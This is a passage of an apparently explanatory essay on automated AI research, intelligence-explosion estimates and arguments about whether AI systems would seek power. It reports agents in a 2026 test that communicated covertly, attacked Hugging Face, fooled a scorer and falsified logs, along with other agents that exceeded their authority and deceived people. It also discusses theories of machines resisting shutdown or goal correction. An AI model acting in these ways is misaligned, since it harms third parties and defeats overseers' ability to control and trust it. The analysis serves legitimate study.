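Tadepalli objects to the usual model because it treats research as a single quantity. In that model, enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress,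 and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and so do less of each.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both values were above 1. Tadepalli warns that this figure is only the share of the chosen inputs that would produce an explosion, not the probability of one. Efficiency was the lower value in 80 per cent of the simulations, so it is the likelier bottleneck.

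The capability estimate assumes that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, though choosing which idea to pursue may take an expert five minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. More importantly, the model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. Its efficiency return is barely above 1 even without that constraint, and any serious shortage of chips for experiments would push it below 1.

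Together, these estimates slightly favour the optimists on the question of acceleration. Software progress could become explosive with a fixed supply of chips only if the returns are in the upper part of the estimated range or experiments matter less than most researchers assume. Neither condition is far-fetched, and nearly all the data come from years when people still did most of the research.

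### The measurement that would decide

Tadepalli thinks the most useful thing to measure is how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task falls in the most advanced models. In the simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

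But the argument about chips needs an experiment, because efficiency can't settle it. A laboratory could give some research teams twice as many AI researchers, keep their computation for experiments the same, and compare how much each team improved its algorithms. Progress would sustain its own acceleration only if doubling the AI researchers multiplied research output by more than 2^(1/r). If r is 1.89, output would have to rise by more than 44 per cent. If r is 1.07, it would have to rise by more than 91 per cent, which leaves almost no room for a bottleneck. If r is below 1, even doubling output would not be enough.

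Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials of this kind but admit they would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers computing budgets at random, and checking how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. One reader of their article doubted that such experiments would add much to what ordinary machine-learning research already covers, and would rather study what stops AI from doing the real tasks, such as its difficulty learning from few examples.

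Outsiders can do little of this. A test at the largest scale needs as much computation as training one of the largest models, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies have not published how much they spend running AI systems for their own research, so outsiders cannot yet confidently calculate even the growth in research effort.

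## How much AI research do AI systems now do, and has it sped up?

Anthropic and OpenAI released figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI systems do. Nearly all have risen fast, but most measure activity, such as lines of code, and a company can produce far more code without finishing its next model much sooner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that assists with research from AI that keeps improving itself with little human direction. It argues that anyone who claims AI is improving itself has to specify how much of the work people still do, and where.

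### Anthropic's measurements

The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. The last row comes from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers that cites a newer Anthropic figure.

| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
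| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times the 2024 level, spring 2026 |
| Average speed-up of a small training program | About 3x, May 2025 | About 52x, April 2026 |
| Cases where a judge preferred Claude's next step to the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's main collection. The 80 per cent figure may be slightly low, because some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people. But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

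For the third measurement, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Every model starts from the same code, so the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work. But the result also depends on how much waste the original program contains, so it doesn't mean Claude could train Anthropic's next model 52 times faster. When AlphaEvolve sped up one step in Gemini's training, the total time fell by only 1 per cent.

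The fourth measurement is meant to assess judgement. Anthropic reviewed its researchers' sessions with Claude and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The test therefore compares Claude with people when they were making mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model rated the suggestions better than the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time. A model like this could give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but it would often make things worse if it made the decisions.

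In the last row, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes it with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much human raters would agree. Any such share also depends on how the raters divide research into pieces, since a hundred small fixes could count for more than one decision about which model to train.

In Anthropic's most impressive example, a group of Claude agents carried out a complete project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the stronger model ended up no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached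 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train or release a model. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

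OpenAI's agents need a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and tasks of a few days are several times longer. The agents improved during those months, so the newest ones may need less help than the average suggests, but OpenAI writes that they still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

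By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If four agents work on the same problem for a day and someone throws away three of the answers, the total is still four agent-workdays.

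Cunningham and colleagues also cite a figure from OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A share can grow that much only if it starts at 1 per cent or less, so it may still be small.

A more convincing sign is that OpenAI's researchers ask one another for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main support channels fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding its regular sessions for people with broken experiments. This suggests that agents are solving problems that used to hold people up. But agents do very little high-level planning, which accounted for a minimal fraction of the text they produced, even in August.

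### How AI can write most of the code and change little

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a research project takes 20 working days and AI then takes over 80 per cent of the coding.

| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | 3 | 3 |
| Writing code | 5 | 1 |
| Checking code | 1 | 2 |
| Running experiments | 8 | 8 |
| Interpreting the results | 3 | 3 |
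| Total | 20 | 17 |

The team now finishes about 18 per cent more projects a year. If code took no time to write or check, each project would still take 14 days, and the increase would be 43 per cent. Anthropic calls this kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law, after a rule from computer engineering. The company already has such a bottleneck, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

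The same reasoning applies to the work that Claude leads. If this work used to take up 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, the other 74 per cent remains, so research goes about 35 per cent faster. The actual gain would be somewhat larger, because AI also speeds up some of the work that researchers lead themselves.

Some of the extra code goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on these errors, so the fixes did not save four years of work on its next model.

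A researcher could start a second project while the first one's experiments run, but only if there are spare chips. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that there are few. When it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the chips assigned to them fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers used most of the freed chips for experiments on other models, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. If so, a thousand more AI researchers would mostly have to wait for chips too.

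Anthropic expects acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. It argues that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. People could then spend nearly all their time choosing directions. In the example, a project that needed only decisions and interpretation would take 6 days instead of 20. But that would also require eliminating the 8 days of experiments, and Anthropic says that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly.

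### Two papers that failed

In the safety project and the training program, Claude succeeded on problems that had a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without one, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's new data differ from the data it was built for. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings.

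Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and access to chips and the internet. Its job was to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired computers that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' early ideas were close to those of the original authors.

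The agents lacked the judgement to pursue those ideas properly. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests. The one working on personalities had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this conclusion a huge leap. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

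They also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds. It identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to weak findings instead of doing better experiments. AI reviewers that could reliably recognise good research would meet one of Minsky's two requirements for a self-improving program in a new area, and developers could use them to train better researchers. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether their reviewer had this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

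Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But the faults were not subtle, and they appeared again when the researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. The agents had not cheated, and they dropped several attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

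The bigger uncertainty is how much of the work at AI companies resembles these questions, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they still write bad conference papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### Has progress as a whole sped up?

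Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research is more modest than its figures on code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in a risk report published in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Staff had reported a fourfold gain in a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. That figure could still be accurate, because one person's output can quadruple while the project is held up by experiments or decisions.

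Cunningham and colleagues set a threshold of 15 per cent more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared it with a figure of about 9 per cent, which they got by assuming a fourfold gain over 16 points. If research as a whole has less than doubled in speed, as Anthropic estimates, the same calculation gives less than 4.5 per cent.

They also state their condition in a form that a company could test. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it should have made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists describe their calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

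Public tests show that AI has been improving faster. Anthropic says the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes its index began to rise faster in early 2024. But Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code a year later, so automated research is very unlikely to have started that acceleration. One possible cause is a new way of training models.

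Automated research may have contributed since then. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. A further acceleration could also be hard to detect. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could establish only that the model managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because it had few longer tasks to test it on.

### What researchers expect

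In a small study published in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that the typical expert gave this acceleration a 20 per cent chance and the typical superforecaster 8 per cent. Heavy spending on chips could also cause such an acceleration, and an intelligence explosion could come after 2029, so these are not quite forecasts of an explosion. The answers also predate all the laboratory figures from 2026.

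In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though probably not yet at the level of the most advanced models. He gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system could still take as long as people do to build a model.

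Clark also wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* with 21 others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced models. Years of progress might then take months or less.

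The paper represents only people who chose to sign it, so unlike a survey, it can't show how many of their colleagues disagree. Clark and Pachocki have seen their companies' internal results, which is a reason to take them seriously, but their companies also benefit when people believe that AI is about to become far more powerful. But Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown the same month, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, and a slowdown would not obviously help OpenAI's sales.

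*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports the paper's estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks. The estimate assumes that AI does all the research and that the returns to research, r, stay near past estimates of 1.2 to 1.9.

How much software must improve before progress speeds up depends heavily on where r falls in this range. In the simple model with a fixed stock of chips, progress becomes ten times as fast once software is 10^(r/(r − 1)) times as capable as it was when AI took over the research. That is about 130 times as capable if r is 1.9, a million times if r is 1.2, and more than a thousand trillion times if r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate. Software might well reach some limit before then.

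Hinton and his co-authors name three things that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion: limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026, a Greek news report). They want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they divide their research spending. The spending reports would supply some of the numbers missing from the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

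## Would a self-improving machine seek power?

I. J. Good did not explain why his machine of 1970 would try to stay switched on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an explanation that requires neither ambition nor malice in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*. He thought people were so bad at writing software that machines should write it instead. These machines would have formal models of their own program and hardware, watch themselves run, and be able to change any part of themselves. No such system existed, but Omohundro knew of at least five groups trying to build one. He argued that such a system would behave in ways its makers had not asked for.

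1. An AI system acts to make its goals more likely. Improving itself would make all its later actions more effective, so almost any goal gives it a reason to do so.
2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose a system prefers chess to checkers, checkers to bridge, and bridge to chess, and pays a cent each time it switches to a game it prefers. After three payments it is back where it started. A system that could inspect itself would remove such faults, and would end up with a utility function, a single scale for scoring every possible outcome.
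3. It would protect this utility function from change.
4. It would resist being turned off, because it could do nothing more for its goals afterwards.
5. It would acquire money, energy and matter, since these help with nearly any goal. Unless its designers chose the goal very carefully, it would have no reason to care how it got them.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He thought a careful choice of utility function could counteract them, and he wanted designers to build in human values from the start.

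The second step is weaker than it looks, because people also have inconsistent preferences and few are ruined by them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that training must produce machines that maximise a utility function, although he assumes it for the sake of argument. The later steps can still hold if the second is wrong, because a machine needs only a goal and some ability to plan to work out that money would be useful.

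### How a machine would judge a change to its goals

Only the third step depends on self-reading. A machine that can see and edit its own goals has to decide which edits to make, and it can judge them only by the goals it has at the time. If its goal is to prove theorems, for example, it would judge a change to that goal by whether the change would help it prove theorems.

| Edit | Theorems proved next year | Chess games won next year | Decision |
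|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | |
| Faster search for proofs | 150 | 0 | Accept |
| New goal: win at chess | 0 | 10,000 | Reject |

After the chess edit, the machine would score its 10,000 wins very highly. But it has to decide whether to make the edit using its current goal, which gives chess no value. Omohundro called a change of goal "a disaster for the system".

The machine would judge other people's edits in the same way. If its makers had given it a slightly wrong goal and wanted to correct it, the machine would judge the correction by the wrong goal and treat it as damage. This is why pessimists think people might get only one chance to set the goals of a very capable machine.

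A machine can reject harmful edits only if it can recognise them. Today's models cannot read their goals in their weights, so they could not tell by inspecting new weights whether those goals were still there. Keeping an exact copy of the old weights would be much easier, and would preserve whatever goals they contained. Which edits a machine would accept also depends on what its goal really is. If its goal were to get a high score for proving theorems, rather than to prove them, it would accept an edit that fixed its score at the maximum.

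Philosophers have found exceptions to the rule that a machine would protect its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that a machine might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it. It might also delete part of a goal that took up a lot of memory and hardly ever mattered. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent with two buttons that wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes the agent want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one restores its original desire. The agent has no reason to preserve its goal, because changing the goal is the best way to achieve it.

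Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They may be right, but the table does not depend on what rationality requires. A machine that compares actions by how many theorems they will produce will reject the chess edit, even if accepting it would not be irrational.

### Bostrom's general form

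Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, restated the argument as two claims that do not depend on self-improvement. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Together they imply that people cannot count on a clever machine to be kind, but can predict some of what it will do. Minsky had imagined an extreme case in which a machine trying to prove a famous mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computers.

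Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He wrote that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also made a weaker claim than Omohundro about survival. Software can copy itself exactly, so a machine might have no reason to protect one copy as long as another kept pursuing the same goal.

### A theorem about keeping options open

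Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words. Other researchers have tried to prove parts of it mathematically, and most of their theorems build on a model introduced in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). In a small example of the idea, a machine stands in front of two doors. One leads to shutdown, which is permanent. The other leads to a workshop, where the machine can stay at a bench or a desk forever. Its only goal is to maximise its average reward in the long run. Suppose shutdown, the bench and the desk are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in some order.

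| Shutdown | Bench | Desk | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Workshop |

The workshop is the better choice for four of the six possible goals because it contains more places. If it had 99 places instead of two, it would be the better choice for 99 per cent of possible goals.

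The theorem covers far more complicated environments. For any assignment of rewards to states, if the lasting outcomes behind one choice include a copy of those behind another (the same pattern under different names), then the choice with more outcomes is best in at least as many of the possible shuffles of those rewards. In the workshop example, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the bench turns any row where shutdown is best into one where the workshop is best. Different rows remain different after the swap, so the rows where shutdown is best can never outnumber the rest.

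Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent already has, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The bench has a power of 2/3, because the agent can stay or move to the desk, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3.

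The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always takes the best action for its goal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They conjecture, but have not proved, that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

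The "tend to avoid shutdown" result is also weaker than it sounds. The theorem treats shutdown as one place among many, and for most goals some other place is best. By the same counting, most goals would lead a robot not to stay forever at any particular spot on the floor.

### What the theorem does not show

Developers don't choose a machine's goal by shuffling rewards, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffles are more likely in practice than others. Thorstad (2026) makes this his main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Shuffling those values could produce a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he nearly became that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would make most shuffles criminal, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous.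 Similarly, a machine that has learned from a great deal of human writing may be very unlikely to acquire most of the goals that the theorem counts.

Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland had ten such states and the workshop had two places, ten out of twelve goals would favour Dreamland. If this really worked, engineers would have an easy way to make machines safe. It is far more plausible that a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If so, its choice depends on how much the options differ by the standard of its actual goals, rather than on how many there are.

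Even if power would help a machine achieve its goals, the machine may not pursue it. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because it would take a long time and they might fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, conquering the world first would slow it down. Gallow also analysed agents with randomly chosen desires. They were somewhat more likely to make choices that left less to chance, preserved their desires, or gave them more choices later, but he found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

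The pessimists' conclusion also requires a machine to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that he finds money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can want power without wanting to destroy every rival, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

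Tarsney defends part of the pessimists' case. He agrees that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but shows that this often fails to predict what an agent will do. If a machine can have either a large sum of money or control of a laboratory, nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The prediction that a machine will seek power becomes more reliable when one option comes close to absolute power, because a machine with absolute power could get both the money and the laboratory. If Tarsney is right, the argument applies only weakly to most of today's agents and more strongly to a machine with a real chance of taking control, which is the kind pessimists worry about. Developers could not safely test how such a machine would behave.

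### Do machines need a wish to dominate?

Two well-known optimists, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have a different reason for rejecting the idea that machines will seek power. They argue that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and is not part of intelligence, and that people who expect it in machines are imagining them as human. Samuel said something similar in 1960 when he denied that a machine has a will.

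LeCun and Pinker's argument about evolution is a good reply to films about vengeful robots, but Bostrom accepts it. He opens his paper with a warning against treating machines as human, and writes that an artificial mind need not care at all about rivals, food or its own survival. The machine he describes takes power because power helps it achieve another goal. If LeCun and Pinker are right, machines will not seek power for its own sake, but they may still seek it for this reason.

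The optimists' better argument is that developers can give machines goals that include ordinary human limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which replied that it would not carry it out because the purpose was to save lives. He concludes that machines with a good grasp of human morality are unlikely to misread instructions so badly. He also thinks most examples of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as a program trained to open chests with keys that ended up collecting the keys instead.

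But a system can understand a rule without following it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how training could encourage power-seeking by accident. Training rewards useful results, and seeking power often leads to them. If developers also punish the power-seeking they notice, they may teach the system to do it discreetly, or only where nobody is looking. The paper cites a study in which language models trained to get the highest score in games took the most power-seeking actions. This partly answers the objection that the theorem is only about ideal agents, because it describes how real training could produce the same behaviour.

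### A successor with different goals

A machine that protects its goals might decline to improve itself. Good noticed that a selfish machine might avoid designing its own replacement, and Löb's theorem means that a machine could not generally prove that its successor would be trustworthy. If training can change a model's goals without anyone noticing, a cautious machine might refuse to train a better one. Gallow's finding that random desires favour choices that leave less to chance also suggests that a machine might avoid improving itself.

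How much doubt would stop the machine from building a successor depends on what it would gain. Suppose the machine expects to prove 100 theorems by itself, while a successor would prove 1,000 if it shared the machine's goal and none if it did not. Building the successor is the better choice if the chance of a shared goal is above 10 per cent. If people are about to replace the machine and it has time for only ten more theorems, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. But small risks of a changed goal add up over many generations.

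Optimists can reasonably count this as a possible brake on recursive self-improvement. But a machine could still seek power without changing its weights, by adding chips, running more copies of itself or improving its scaffold. Developers could also train the next model themselves. AI systems already do much of the work on their own successors at Anthropic. This suggests that they do little to protect whatever goals they have, which is mildly reassuring but also removes the brake on self-improvement.

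### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

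METR concluded that the agents attacked another company mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, which they could pass only by fooling the scorer. They could already produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

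The agents gathered information, recruited one another and tried to hide what they had done, all of which look like instrumental goals. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the message board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. The agents also studied how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

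Many agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task, which weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. But the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes the reasoning of an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The finding about motive is less certain than the finding about what happened. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and had to leave much of the work to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They inferred motives largely from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, and models can express only part of what happens inside them in words. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report discloses any other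 removals important to its conclusions.

Other evidence from 2026 shows similar behaviour on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in 10 of those runs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, but it never took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence.

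OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. It had also paused some training by then. The decision shows that a developer can find this fault before release and give up revenue because of it, but also that OpenAI had not managed to train the fault out of one of its most advanced models.

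### Overreach and the pursuit of power

None of this is evidence that machines seek power for its own sake. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish them, or seem to finish them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The report came out before the attack on Hugging Face, but METR's account of the motive, that the agents were trying to pass a test, fits the same pattern.

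An agent that exceeds its authority to pass a test has no use for what it gained once the test is over. Developers can make such behaviour less likely by removing impossible tasks, rewarding agents for admitting failure and using scorers that are harder to fool. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have a reason to keep its gains and to behave well until it could use them, and better tests would do much less to prevent that.

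This does little to reassure pessimists, because their argument never required a machine to value power for its own sake. Omohundro's machine resists being turned off so it can finish its work, and Bostrom's acquires resources to count sand. The agents in July did the same kind of thing for a test that lasted a few days. A task lasting years would give an agent more reason to secure money, computing power and protection from interference. An agent that pursues a high score also has a reason to control whatever produces the score, which in most real work is a person.

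Optimists can answer that the amount of power an agent seeks should depend on its task, and most tasks need very little. This is a fair point about tasks with a clear end, but it is less reassuring about instructions such as "make this company as profitable as possible", which can never be completed. The July agents also took far more than their task should have required, partly because they were wrong about what the scorer would check.

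METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. If an agent started one and kept it running after its task had ended, that would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking than anything in the July attack.

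## Could such a machine win control, and what stands in its way?

A machine that sought power would have to take it from people who own the chips, run the power stations and have their own AI systems. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one machine could become so much more capable than its rivals that these obstacles would not stop it. Yudkowsky described a system whose improvements to itself build on one another until, perhaps within weeks or even hours, it can take over the world. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson thought this quite unlikely, while Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely unless civilisation collapsed first.

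### One winner or many

In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why the story should be more believable when a machine replaces the company.

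Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, had already tried something similar. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that worked this way for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

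Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own resources. Engelbart's team got better tools but kept the same brains, like the chip engineers in Yudkowsky's later argument.

The two agreed on many conditions that let one competitor dominate. A lead tends to be large when each win makes the next one easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when the first to seize a resource can defend it easily. It tends to be small when information leaks, or when competitors buy from one another, because the winner's suppliers then share its gains. Yudkowsky added that many people can use the same good design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them.

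Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less unequal. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily to others. So far AI looks more like industry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that models anyone can download are only months behind the most capable ones. This supports Hanson but doesn't settle the dispute, because we don't know how much a lead of a few months matters.

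### What a six-month lead is worth

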